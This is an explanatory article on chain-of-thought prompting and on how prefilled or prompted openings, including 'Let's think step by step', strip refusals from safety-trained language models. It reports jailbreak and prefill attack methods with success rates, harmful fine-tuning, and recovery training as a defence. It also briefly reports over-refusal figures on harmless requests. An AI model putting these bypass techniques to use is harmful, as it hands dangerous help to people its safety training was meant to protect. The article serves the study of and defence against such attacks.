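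It chooses by how sure the model is of the final answer. Let $A$ be the set of positions that the answer occupies in a reply, such as the digits of a number. At each position $t$ in $A$, let $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ be the probabilities of the most probable token and the runner-up. The confidence is the average gap between them:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{t \in A} \left( p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)} \right)$$

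A value near 1 means that no other token was likely, and a value near 0 means that another token was almost as likely as the top one.

In one problem, glasses cost $5 each, every second glass costs 60% of that, and Kylar wants to buy 16. PaLM 2-L's default reply was "$60.00", a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.029. The tenth most probable first token led to a reply that began "We can calculate", worked through the discount and reached the correct answer, $64, with a confidence of 0.994.

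Another question was whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year. The default reply began with the actor's full name and gave the answer "odd", with low confidence. A reply that began with "Cage" gave the year, 1964, and then the correct answer, "even", with a confidence of 0.978. Although the surname is not an instruction to reason, it happened to start a sentence in which the year came before the answer.

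For 88 of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, of the ten replies, the one with the most confident answer contained a chain of thought. Picking that reply gave the right answer to 72% of the 100 questions, compared with 44% for the default reply and 37% for the reply that was most probable as a whole.

The next table shows results on the whole GSM8K test set, in percent.

| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM 2-L |
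|---|---|---|
| Most probable token throughout | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Ten random replies, majority vote | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| Ten first tokens, most confident answer | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 17.5 | 75.1 |
| Ten first tokens after the phrase, answers pooled by confidence | 48.4 | 87.0 |

Sampling replies at random helped little because the models strongly preferred to start with an answer, so ten samples were mostly direct answers. Taking ten different first tokens forces variety where it matters most. Later positions offer less choice. Once a reply has started with "5", a different second or third token seldom corrects it, although in the birth-year task a change partway through the sentence could still introduce the year.

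In the sum over openings, the base model gave good openings a low $p(c \mid x)$ even though $p(\text{correct} \mid x, c)$ was high. Wang and Zhou conclude that prompts mostly bring out reasoning the model could already produce. Their evidence is strong where the reasoning is short. On coin-flip problems with two possible flips, the procedure raised PaLM 2-L's accuracy from 70% to 94%. With four flips, accuracy rose only from 48% to 55%, because the model lost track of the coin's state. For harder artificial tasks like this, worked examples in the prompt seem to teach the model a method, which no choice of first token can do.

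The 63.2% also depends on choosing an opening separately for each question, after generating a reply from all ten, so it is not the accuracy of any single opening. This takes roughly ten times the computation of a normal reply, and it requires an answer that a program can locate. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) proposes a more general version without a fixed answer format, and reports further gains even on models trained to reason.

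Instruction tuning had a similar effect to the search. The instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L scored 67.8% with no phrase and no search, close to the 63.2% the base model scored when the search tried ten first tokens. Good openings were already among the tuned model's most likely ones, so trying less likely ones improved its score less.

### What the phrase is worth now

The sum over openings shows why "Let's think step by step" has lost most of its value. Suppose that a share $q$ of a model's replies open with reasoning unprompted. Let $r$ be the accuracy of these replies and $d$ the accuracy of the others, which open with an answer. Forcing every reply to open with reasoning changes the overall accuracy by

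$$r - \big(q\,r + (1-q)\,d\big) = (1-q)(r-d)$$

Suppose $r$ = 80% and $d$ = 20%. The phrase adds 54 points if the model reasons unprompted in 10% of its replies, but only three if it does so in 95% of them. As before, this assumes the problems in the two groups are equally hard. It also assumes the phrase leads to reasoning as good as the model's unprompted reasoning.

The share $q$ began to rise soon after Kojima and colleagues' experiment. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) found that ChatGPT models wrote out chains of thought without being asked on puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. They also solved a large majority of these puzzles when told to give the shortest possible answer, so $d$ had risen too. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 reasoned by default when given a reasoning problem. *AI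 Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes prompting as the first of three phases in which explicit reasoning moved steadily deeper into the model.

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, measured how much of the gain remained in three models from 2024 with seven or eight billion parameters. Like Kojima and colleagues, they put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the reply. These are the results on GSM8K, in percent.

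| Model | No phrase | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B (specialised in mathematics) | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 |

Llama gained 14 points because it still sometimes gave its answer before its reasoning. In one problem about mixing two fruit drinks, the right answer is 15 litres of water. Llama opened with "16 liters", reached 15 partway through its explanation, and then continued until it returned to 16. Mathstral started with the first calculation and got 15.

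Worked examples, which had beaten the phrase in 2022, now lowered accuracy. With examples from GSM8K's own training set, Mathstral never scored above 74.2%, almost ten points less than with the bare question. Pushkin and colleagues' explanation is that examples show a model how to reason but also distract it by pushing it to copy an unfamiliar style and format. A model that already reasons well gets only the distraction. They expect the phrase to eventually lower accuracy too, because it also replaces the model's own opening with one that a person wrote.

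Their models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. A reasoning model always writes a chain of thought first, so its $q$ is effectively 1. The formula therefore predicts that asking it to think step by step won't help.

Wording can still matter. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, the first of the Wharton School's "Prompting Science" reports, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that small changes in a prompt, or in how answers are scored, can give dramatically different results for the same model. But all-purpose phrases have become less useful. The fourth study in the series covered prompts that tell a model to act as an expert. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, Meincke recalls that people assumed these prompts would really help, but says they matter less today.

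People still use old phrases in new prompts. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (Romanov and Niederer, 2025) reprints a prompt from a study of how well chatbots summarize research. The prompt asks for a summary of an abstract, then tells the chatbot to take a deep breath and work on the problem step by step. That phrase became known for working well at the start of a base model's answers to school mathematics. Yang and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that it would help a chatbot summarize an abstract.

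The other factor in the formula, $r - d$, depends on the task. Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with reasoning and 56.1% without. They also ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On MMLU, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the reply.

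Gains on GSM8K reached 66.9 points, but the baseline prompt told the model to answer immediately. The figure therefore measures the benefit of reasoning, not the effect of asking a model to reason. Most of the benefit came from carrying out calculations correctly, and models did even better when they wrote a formal plan and had a separate program do the calculations.

On some tasks $r$ is lower than $d$. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such tasks in psychology, among those that people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. In one test, the model sees fifteen strings of letters that follow the same hidden rules and must judge whether a new string follows them too. People often sense the pattern without being able to state it. GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first, where guessing gives 50%. Claude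 3 Opus fell from 70.7% to 62.7%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score hardly changed.

Reasoning also made all six models tested worse at recognizing faces, which are hard to describe in words. It did no consistent harm on three other tasks where people make mistakes. In one of these, people struggle to keep many features in mind at once, but the text given to a model contains them all.

With newer models, researchers usually compare results with a reasoning mode on and off, and the findings are still mixed. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested tasks that involve individual letters, such as spotting palindromes. Qwen3.6-27B did better with its reasoning mode off when it was given one worked example, and for Gemma4-31B the mode made essentially no difference on most of the tasks. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really means, where the literal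 reading is misleading. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the first intuition was sometimes right and further reasoning led the model away from it.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people know or believe, and found that they failed more often when they reasoned for longer. Capping the length of the reasoning reduced the failures, so the extra thinking caused at least some of them, and the pattern can't be explained only by models thinking longer about harder questions.

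## The same phrase on harmful questions

In *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* (December 2022), Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI's models 200 questions that a responsible model should not help with. Each model answered them both normally and with "Let's think step by step", a phrase known for improving arithmetic, at the start of the answer. The newest model, text-davinci-003, discouraged the harmful behaviour in 78% of its normal answers, but in only 25% of those that opened with the phrase.

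### 200 harmful questions

Text-davinci-002 generated the questions itself. The researchers gave it three sample questions and asked for more that were racist, stereotypical, sexist, illegal, toxic or harmful. They regularly replaced the samples with the model's own questions to increase variety, and removed near-duplicates. They then collected five answers per question in each condition and labelled each answer by hand as encouraging or discouraging harm.

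The table gives the percentage of answers that discouraged harm. Kojima and colleagues' baseline forced the model to answer at once, but the baseline here left the answer slot empty, so the 78% reflects how text-davinci-003 behaved when it generated its own opening.

| Model | No phrase | "Let's think step by step" | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 19 | 18 | −1 |
| text-davinci-002 | 19 | 15 | −4 |
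| text-davinci-003 | 78 | 25 | −53 |

Text-davinci-003 is the same underlying model as text-davinci-002, but trained with an improved form of reinforcement learning to bring its answers closer to what people prefer. Its rate of discouraging harm fell the most partly because it started highest, since a model that discourages harm in 19% of its answers can't drop by 53 points. But it also lost a larger share of its discouraging answers, about two-thirds, compared with a fifth for text-davinci-002.

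The newer training raised the share of discouraging answers by 59 points without the phrase (from 19% to 78%), but by only 10 points with it (from 15% to 25%). About five-sixths of the improvement therefore depended on the model choosing its own opening. This fits later evidence that refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of a reply.

Shaikh and colleagues also read a sample of cases where the phrase had turned a harmless answer from text-davinci-002 into a harmful one. The model always set out the harmful steps openly. In 13% of these answers, it first described the behaviour as harmful but usually helped anyway. When a model encouraged harm both with and without the phrase, the answer with the phrase was more detailed.

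"Step by step" may also have a second meaning here. Many of the questions ask how to do something, and for these the obvious way to continue the phrase is with a list of instructions. That list is itself the answer, whereas the steps in an arithmetic problem are the reasoning that leads to it.

### Stereotypes and the "unknown" option

The rest of the study used three existing tests of social bias. Two of them, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, contain pairs of sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. The researchers took 1,508 pairs from each and asked the model which sentence was more accurate. The third test, BBQ, asks questions about short scenes. The researchers used 1,100 of these questions, all with scenes that don't contain the answer. Every question in the three tests had a third option that meant "unknown", which was always the correct answer, though its wording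 and position varied. As in Kojima and colleagues' experiment, the model first wrote its reasoning, and a second call then extracted its choice.

With the phrase, text-davinci-002 chose "unknown" less often on all three tests, by an average of 24 points on CrowS-Pairs, 22 on StereoSet and 6 on BBQ. One question was whether it was more accurate to say that an American soldier recovering in hospital was called Mike or Chen Lang. A model that answered directly chose "Not known". With the phrase, it chose Mike. Its reasoning took Mike to be American because the sentence said so, but found nothing about Chen Lang's nationality, although the other sentence described him identically.

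In 45% of the errors sampled from the stereotype tests, the model openly used the stereotype in its reasoning. In the rest, it stated some facts and jumped to a biased conclusion. In 37% of the sample, it also invented details that settled a question the text had left open.

The phrase's effect also seemed to depend on where the prompt placed the options and labels. In one layout, text-davinci-001 did slightly better on CrowS-Pairs with the phrase, choosing "unknown" 24% of the time instead of 21%. In another, it did much worse, choosing "unknown" 23% of the time instead of 52%.

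Text-davinci-003 did two points better on average on the stereotype tests with the phrase, though it did worse in two of the six combinations of test and layout. The same model lost 53 points on the harmful questions, so the two effects probably have different causes. In a multiple-choice test, the right answer is one of the options rather than a refusal, and the model can still pick it after any amount of reasoning.

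The researchers tested the effect of size on three models from the same generation, again using only stereotype questions. On CrowS-Pairs, the phrase lowered the smallest model's score by 6 points, the middle one's by 14 and the largest one's by 29. On StereoSet, the losses were 4, 10 and 31 points. On BBQ, the two smaller models gained 15 and 21 points and the largest lost 5. Google's Flan models, which were explicitly trained to reason, showed a similar pattern. The smallest, with 80 million parameters, gained an average of 13 points, while the larger ones generally lost about 5, with no further decline at the largest sizes. According to the paper's abstract, harmful chains of thought increase with model size, but the researchers measured this only for stereotypes.

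The effect on stereotypes nearly disappeared in text-davinci-003 when the prompt instructed the model to treat people from different groups equally and to choose the unknown option when it lacked information. The model chose "unknown" at least 95% of the time on every test, and adding the phrase lowered its score by only about one point on average. Text-davinci-002 scored just as well with the instruction alone but still lost almost 12 points when the phrase was added. The newer model could evidently keep following an instruction through a chain of thought. But the instruction also revealed the right answer to every question, so this is a weak test of whether the model had become less biased. The researchers did not try a similar instruction on the harmful questions.

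### Reasoning or displacement?

Shaikh and colleagues say the exact mechanism is hard to identify. They suggest that a model prompted to "think" gets around its value alignment, the training that steers it towards behaviour people approve of. They think ChatGPT users who got past its restrictions by asking it to play a character were also giving the model tokens to "think" with.

A simpler explanation is that a model which usually refuses in its first few words can't do so when those words are already written. If so, any opening that displaces the refusal would do similar damage, whether or not it leads to reasoning.

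A neutral opening would help separate the two. Let $s$ be "Let's think step by step" and $n$ an opening that neither refuses, nor agrees, nor mentions thinking. The loss of safe answers splits into two parts:

$$p(\text{safe} \mid x) - p(\text{safe} \mid x, s) = \big[p(\text{safe} \mid x) - p(\text{safe} \mid x, n)\big] + \big[p(\text{safe} \mid x, n) - p(\text{safe} \mid x, s)\big]$$

For text-davinci-003 the left side is 53 points. The first bracket is the loss from replacing the model's own opening with any other, and the second is the further loss from the reasoning phrase. If the neutral opening accounted for 50 points, displacement would explain nearly all of the loss, and if it accounted for 5, something about the phrase would explain nearly all of it.

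Kojima and colleagues had run this control for arithmetic, with openings such as "It's a beautiful day," but Shaikh and colleagues did not run it for harmful questions. They mention only, without giving figures, that prompts telling the model to think quickly, or not to think step by step, seemed to produce less toxic answers. That would count against pure displacement.

Three later experiments come closer. In the earliest, reported in *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) instructed GPT-4 to begin its reply with an agreeable opening, rather than prefilling the opening themselves, and it answered harmful requests. The effect disappeared when they replaced the opening with "Hello!" They argue that the agreeable opening makes the model's training objectives conflict. The model is trained to follow harmless instructions, including those about how to begin, but its original training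 on text makes a refusal unlikely after an agreeable opening. A refusal can naturally follow "Hello!"

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) used actual prefills, mainly on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model refused all 100 harmful requests without a prefill, but only 3 when its reply began with an agreeable opening. Kwon also tried harmless openings on the same requests, including promises of a fun fact or a poem. The model then refused only 0% to 7% of the requests, so an opening can prevent a refusal without agreeing to the request. But none of the replies with the poem opening gave harmful instructions, compared with 47% of those with the agreeable one.

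A model can therefore skip the refusal without giving a harmful answer. The poem opening replaced the refusal but also changed the subject. "Let's think step by step" introduces no other subject, so the obvious thing to think about is the question.

Not every opening removes the refusal. When Kwon used one that only acknowledged the question, the model still refused 41 of 70 harmful requests. The effect seems to depend on how naturally a refusal can follow the opening. A refusal follows easily after a greeting, less often after an acknowledgement, and hardly ever after a promise of content. This ordering combines results from different models and methods, so it is more a hypothesis than a finding. If it's right, the displacement reading, on which any opening will do, is too strong.

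The third experiment shows that a model can stop refusing without any reasoning. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) used 154 questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused when they were open-ended but answered correctly when they were multiple-choice. With the options shown and no instruction about format, the reply had about a 0.5 probability of beginning with "I", the model's usual first word when refusing. An instruction to reply with only a letter cut that probability to about 0.05. Telling the model that the question was multiple-choice, without requiring a letter-only reply, left it between 0.34 and 0.52.

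This fits displacement well, since a one-letter answer leaves no room for a refusal or a chain of thought. A good score on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge is also weak evidence of whether a model would refuse the same question in conversation. Llama answered the multiple-choice versions correctly about equally often whether or not it refused the open ones.

These results suggest that a model can stop refusing without reasoning first, but none of the three experiments tried "Let's think step by step", so the 53 points still can't be divided between the two brackets. Reasoning is a more convincing explanation for the stereotype test results, because the written chains often contain the mistake that led to the wrong choice.

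### The 200 questions on later models

The closest replication came eight months after the original. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment*, Bhardwaj and Poria (2023) asked ten models the same 200 questions, with and without the phrase. GPT-4 judged the answers, and it agreed with three human experts more than 98% of the time in a check of 400 answers. The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of questions that received a harmful answer, for some of the models. All but the first two in the table are open-weight models built on Meta's Llama.

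| Model | No phrase | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.7 | 49.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.5 | 53.2 |
| StableBeluga-13B | 2.6 | 63.0 |
| StableBeluga-7B | 10.2 | 75.5 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2-7B | 72.2 | 86.0 |

The pattern from 2022 reappears in the open-weight models. Vicuna and StableBeluga rarely gave harmful answers without the phrase and often did with it. The fine-tuned Llama-2 already answered most of the questions harmfully, so the phrase could add fewer harmful answers. Some extra safety training made little difference. After Bhardwaj and Poria trained Vicuna-7B further on harmless conversations, its rates of harmful answers were 1.5% without the phrase and 48.5% with it.

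The phrase barely changed the rates for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and on a larger set of 1,960 harmful questions it raised them by less than one point. OpenAI's safety training had probably improved, but the phrase's position at the end of the prompt may also explain the result. In a chat model that replies in a separate turn, this may have placed the phrase in the user's message, where it could not displace a refusal. The rates for these two models also leave out any questions that OpenAI's content policy blocked.

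More recent replications have focused on stereotypes. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) repeated the stereotype half of the study for questions about gender, using the same phrase and two-stage procedure. They tested five open-weight models, including the reasoning model QwQ. The table gives the percentage of "unknown" answers, first without the phrase and then with it.

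| Model | BBQ | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43.2 → 76.1 | 32.2 → 40.4 | 45.8 → 48.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5 → 94.8 | 59.6 → 59.6 | 69.1 → 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.5 → 97.3 | 81.6 → 74.5 | 70.6 → 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.9 → 99.9 | 78.4 → 69.0 | 92.0 → 90.1 |
| QwQ | 97.2 → 98.8 | 63.9 → 63.9 | 78.2 → 76.7 |

The phrase helped Llama and Mistral, sometimes by a lot. The Qwen models lost up to nine points on StereoSet, much less than text-davinci-002 had. The largest loss was on a fourth test, about social class, where QwQ fell from 85.1% to 68.1%. Pearman and colleagues found that the reasoning was about as logical before biased answers as before "unknown" ones. The models answered "unknown" when their reasoning mentioned that there was not enough information to answer.

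Two other studies compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones on BBQ and got different results. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning*, found that a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's output) correctly chose "unknown" 90% of the time, compared with 82% for its instruction-tuned counterpart, Llama-3.1-8B. Luo, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*, tested the same two models and got 78.9% for the reasoning model and 80.0% for the other. The results likely differ because Luo and colleagues asked both models to reason, while Wu and colleagues used a different prompt for each. In a larger pair based on Qwen2.5-32B, the instruction-tuned model led by 98.7% to 91.7%.

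Both groups found that stereotyped reasoning was associated with wrong answers. Wu and colleagues gave DeepSeek's chains of thought to the instruction-tuned models, once whole and once without the steps that GPT-4o had marked as biased. Accuracy was higher without those steps, which suggests that the biased text itself causes some of the errors. But skipping the reasoning entirely lowered accuracy. Luo and colleagues prefilled the thinking block with a sentence saying that the thinking was finished, so that the model answered directly, and average accuracy fell by more than ten points in both models they tried.

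For harmful requests, the evidence on reasoning models points the other way. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found them much safer with their reasoning turned off. With it on, they failed to refuse between 51% and 66% of 313 harmful requests. These models reason without being asked, so the experiment tests the effect of reasoning, not of the phrase. It doesn't settle the older argument either, because turning the reasoning off both removes the chain of thought and moves the answer, where a refusal would go, back to the start of the reply.

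Chen and colleagues then trained the models to decide whether to refuse before they began to reason. They first trained a small classifier to predict which requests a safer model would refuse, then used its predictions as an extra training signal for the reasoning model's internal state, averaged over the request's tokens. They also trained the model on direct refusals of harmful requests and reasoned answers to harmless ones. After this training, the three models failed to refuse just 5% to 7% of the 313 requests and performed about as well as before on reasoning tests. Since the trained models tend to refuse harmful requests without reasoning about them, the result does not show whether they could reason about such a request and still refuse.

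## Why refusals depend on the first few words

When Qi and colleagues gave their 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B, 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Gemma-7B-1.1-IT, a similar model from Google, began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable". The researchers argued that most of the models' safety depends on these stock phrases, because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They called this shallow safety alignment.

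### A refusal phrase on a base model

Qi and colleagues first prefilled refusal phrases in the replies of base models. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to the same 330 requests.

| Prefilled opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

When given the first five words of its reply, Gemma's base model produced harmful answers less often than the safety-trained version, which produced them 2.1% of the time without a prefill. The likely reason is that the base model has learned from ordinary text that people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to do what they were asked. "I apologize" alone works less well, presumably because an apology can still lead to an answer. The same kind of learned pattern likely explains the effect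 of "First," in Kojima and colleagues' list of openings.

Safety training could therefore take a shortcut and just make a refusal phrase very likely, because the base model can already continue one. The table shows that this shortcut exists, but not that developers' training takes it.

### Comparing two models token by token

To find out, Qi and colleagues measured how far each safety-trained model's predictions had moved from those of its base model. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If $P(v)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to token $v$, and $Q(v)$ is the base model's, then

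$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical, and grows when the trained model assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "I" and "Here". If the trained model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 1.76 with natural logarithms. If the trained model gives 0.6 and 0.4 and the base model gives 0.5 to each, the divergence is about 0.02.

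The researchers had a version of GPT-3.5 without working safety training write a harmful answer to each request. At each token of the answer, they gave both models the request and the answer so far, and compared their predictions for the next token. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence between the predictions was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in the newer Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5.

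At the first token, the trained model predicts a refusal and the base model doesn't. A few tokens into a harmful answer, the two make similar predictions, and the base model usually predicts more of the same answer.

The later divergence is not zero, and KL divergence counts every kind of difference, including style. When Bach and colleagues looked at the tokens that the base model still favoured more than the trained model did, most were punctuation, formatting and common words. The curve shows where training changed the model most, but not whether the trained model would continue a harmful answer.

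Qi and colleagues tested this dependence directly by prefilling safety-trained models' replies with the first few tokens of harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was 42.1% with five prefilled tokens, 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with forty, so most of the increase came from the first five.

After forty tokens, 43% of the replies still did not count as harmful. Deeper safety training may not be the reason, since even the base model with no prefill gave harmful answers only 68.6% of the time. The researchers also counted a reply as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the highest of five harmfulness scores. However, they left out the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), and leaving it out generally makes prefilling more successful.

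Like the agreeable openings in Kwon's experiment, these prefills both replace the refusal and begin to comply. The results show that a model seldom abandons a harmful start, but not how much of the effect a neutral opening would produce.

### A refusal in numbers

The sum over openings shows how a model can look safe and still be this easy to redirect. Sort the replies to a harmful request into those with a refusal opening, $R$, and those with any other opening, $N$:

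$$p(\text{harmful} \mid x) = p(R \mid x)\,p(\text{harmful} \mid x, R) + p(N \mid x)\,p(\text{harmful} \mid x, N)$$

The table applies this to three imaginary models.

| | Base model | Shallow training | Deeper training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that open with a refusal | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Harmful after a refusal opening | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Harmful after another opening | 75% | 75% | 5% |
| **Harmful overall** | 67.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
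| **Harmful when another opening is prefilled** | 75% | 75% | 5% |

The shallow training changed only the first row. It cut the overall rate from 67.6% to 1.7%, because the model now rarely begins with an opening that leads to a harmful answer. A prefill supplies such an opening every time, and the rate goes back up to 75%. The deeper training also changed the third row.

These two kinds of training produce similar results (1.7% and 1.0%) on an ordinary safety test, in which the model writes its own opening, so a developer who ran only that test would have little reason to look further.

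Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which safety is exactly one token deep. Let $h$ be a harmful answer with first token $h_1$. Its probability is

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_2, h_3, \dots \mid x, h_1)$$

If training sets the first factor to 0, the product is 0 even when the second factor is 1. The model would then never write this answer unaided, but would complete it with certainty if someone supplied the first token. The researchers argue that the same weakness helps explain several other attacks, which work by making the model less likely to begin with a refusal.

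Further training can also make a refusal opening less likely, even by accident. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, six updates to its parameters raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. Training it instead to summarize ordinary conversations raised the rate to 23.4%. The researchers suggest that chat models learn to open with a polite preamble, while the example summaries start without one. This mismatch causes large corrections at the first tokens, which may also disturb the refusal phrases.

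They then repeated the training with a penalty for changing the model's predictions, strong for the first five tokens and weak for the rest. After training on the harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after full training without the penalty. After training on the summaries, the rate was 3.2%, and the model's summaries were almost as good as without the penalty. A strong penalty at every position also kept the model safe, but stopped it from learning much. When trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 2.1% instead of 41.7%. Protecting the first five tokens was enough to preserve most refusals, which is further evidence that refusals depend on those tokens.

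### Why training leaves the gap

The two usual stages of safety training give a model little practice at refusing after it has started a harmful answer. In instruction tuning, people write example refusals that decline from the first word. Nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then declines, so the model sees no examples of this.

The second stage trains the model on its own replies, and a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces other replies to correct. If it opens with a refusal in 999 of every 1,000 replies to harmful requests, only about ten of 10,000 such training replies could show what the model writes after a different opening. Training can also correct those ten by making their openings rarer, which leaves even fewer to learn from.

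Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that the model learns little from the later words of a refusal. In the usual training method, the push towards the correct token is proportional to one minus the probability that the model already gives it. If a base model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 as the first token, the push is proportional to 0.98. Once the reply reads "I cannot fulfill your", the model might give "request" a probability of 0.95, so the push is proportional to only 0.05.

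Lyu and colleagues prove that training concentrates on the early tokens if the base model is almost certain of every later one. Real models are less certain. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but then levelled off at around 0.5. The training signal on later tokens is therefore weaker than at the start but not negligible, so the proof is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Bach and colleagues also think the training signal fades along the reply, but they attribute this to early tokens influencing every later prediction while late ones influence few.

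Both arguments help explain why training changes the later tokens so little. Neither fully explains why the model doesn't stop once it has begun a harmful answer. In a normal refusal, the later tokens always follow a refusal opening, so training more strongly on them would only teach the model to finish refusals. The more important cause is probably the lack of examples in which the model begins a harmful answer and then abandons it, and developers can add such examples.

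### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues did so with what they call safety recovery examples. Each one combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The reply starts with the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, then breaks off and refuses. Training raises

$$\log p(r \mid x, h_1, \dots, h_k)$$

The harmful tokens are to the right of the bar, so the model learns to write the refusal that follows them, not the tokens themselves. The resulting text is barely coherent because the refusal can begin mid-sentence. This is partly why such examples rarely occur in normal training.

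The researchers made 256 of these combinations and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on them. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gave an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. To keep the model helpful, they also trained it on four harmless requests, paired with its own earlier answers, for every safety example. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, before and after fine-tuning.

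| Prefilled harmful tokens | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 57.0 | 4.5 |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions in the harmful answers, so the training had affected more than the first few words, as intended. General quality fell only slightly. In a test where a judge compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, the share of the model's answers that the judge preferred fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

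The protection extended only partly to other attacks. The success rate of one attack that works through the wording of the request fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. After further training on harmful examples, the model still gave harmful answers 55.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the original model after the same training. The researchers lacked Meta's training data, so they had to patch a finished model. They expect that including recovery examples in the original training would work better.

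### Longer prefills

The forty-token test was well within the 100 tokens used in training. Lyu and colleagues trained the same model on recovery examples that always contained 50 harmful tokens. The protection weakened steadily as the prefill got longer, with an attack success rate of 3.8% at 25 prefilled tokens, 9.0% at 50, 13.2% at 75 and 20.9% at 100. Training on ordinary refusals was still far worse, leaving the rate between 75% and 84%.

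In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer prefills, up to 2,500 tokens. They tested a version of Gemma-2-9B with recovery training on four sets of harmful requests. After 500 harmful tokens, it refused in 47% to 61% of cases, while the standard version almost never did. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 tokens. The researchers detected refusals by searching the next 50 tokens for typical phrases, so they may have missed cases where a model changed course in some other way.

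Further training also easily erased the effect of recovery training. After 50 steps on harmless instructions, the Gemma model's refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens dropped from 90% to 10%. A company that adapts a model to its own work could cause this without noticing, since the model would probably still refuse harmful requests when it wrote its own opening.

Recovery training may also make models refuse more harmless requests, though the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues write that it substantially increases over-refusal, but their figures for Gemma show no increase on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words. Gemma wrongly refused 12.8% of them with recovery training and 14.0% without it.

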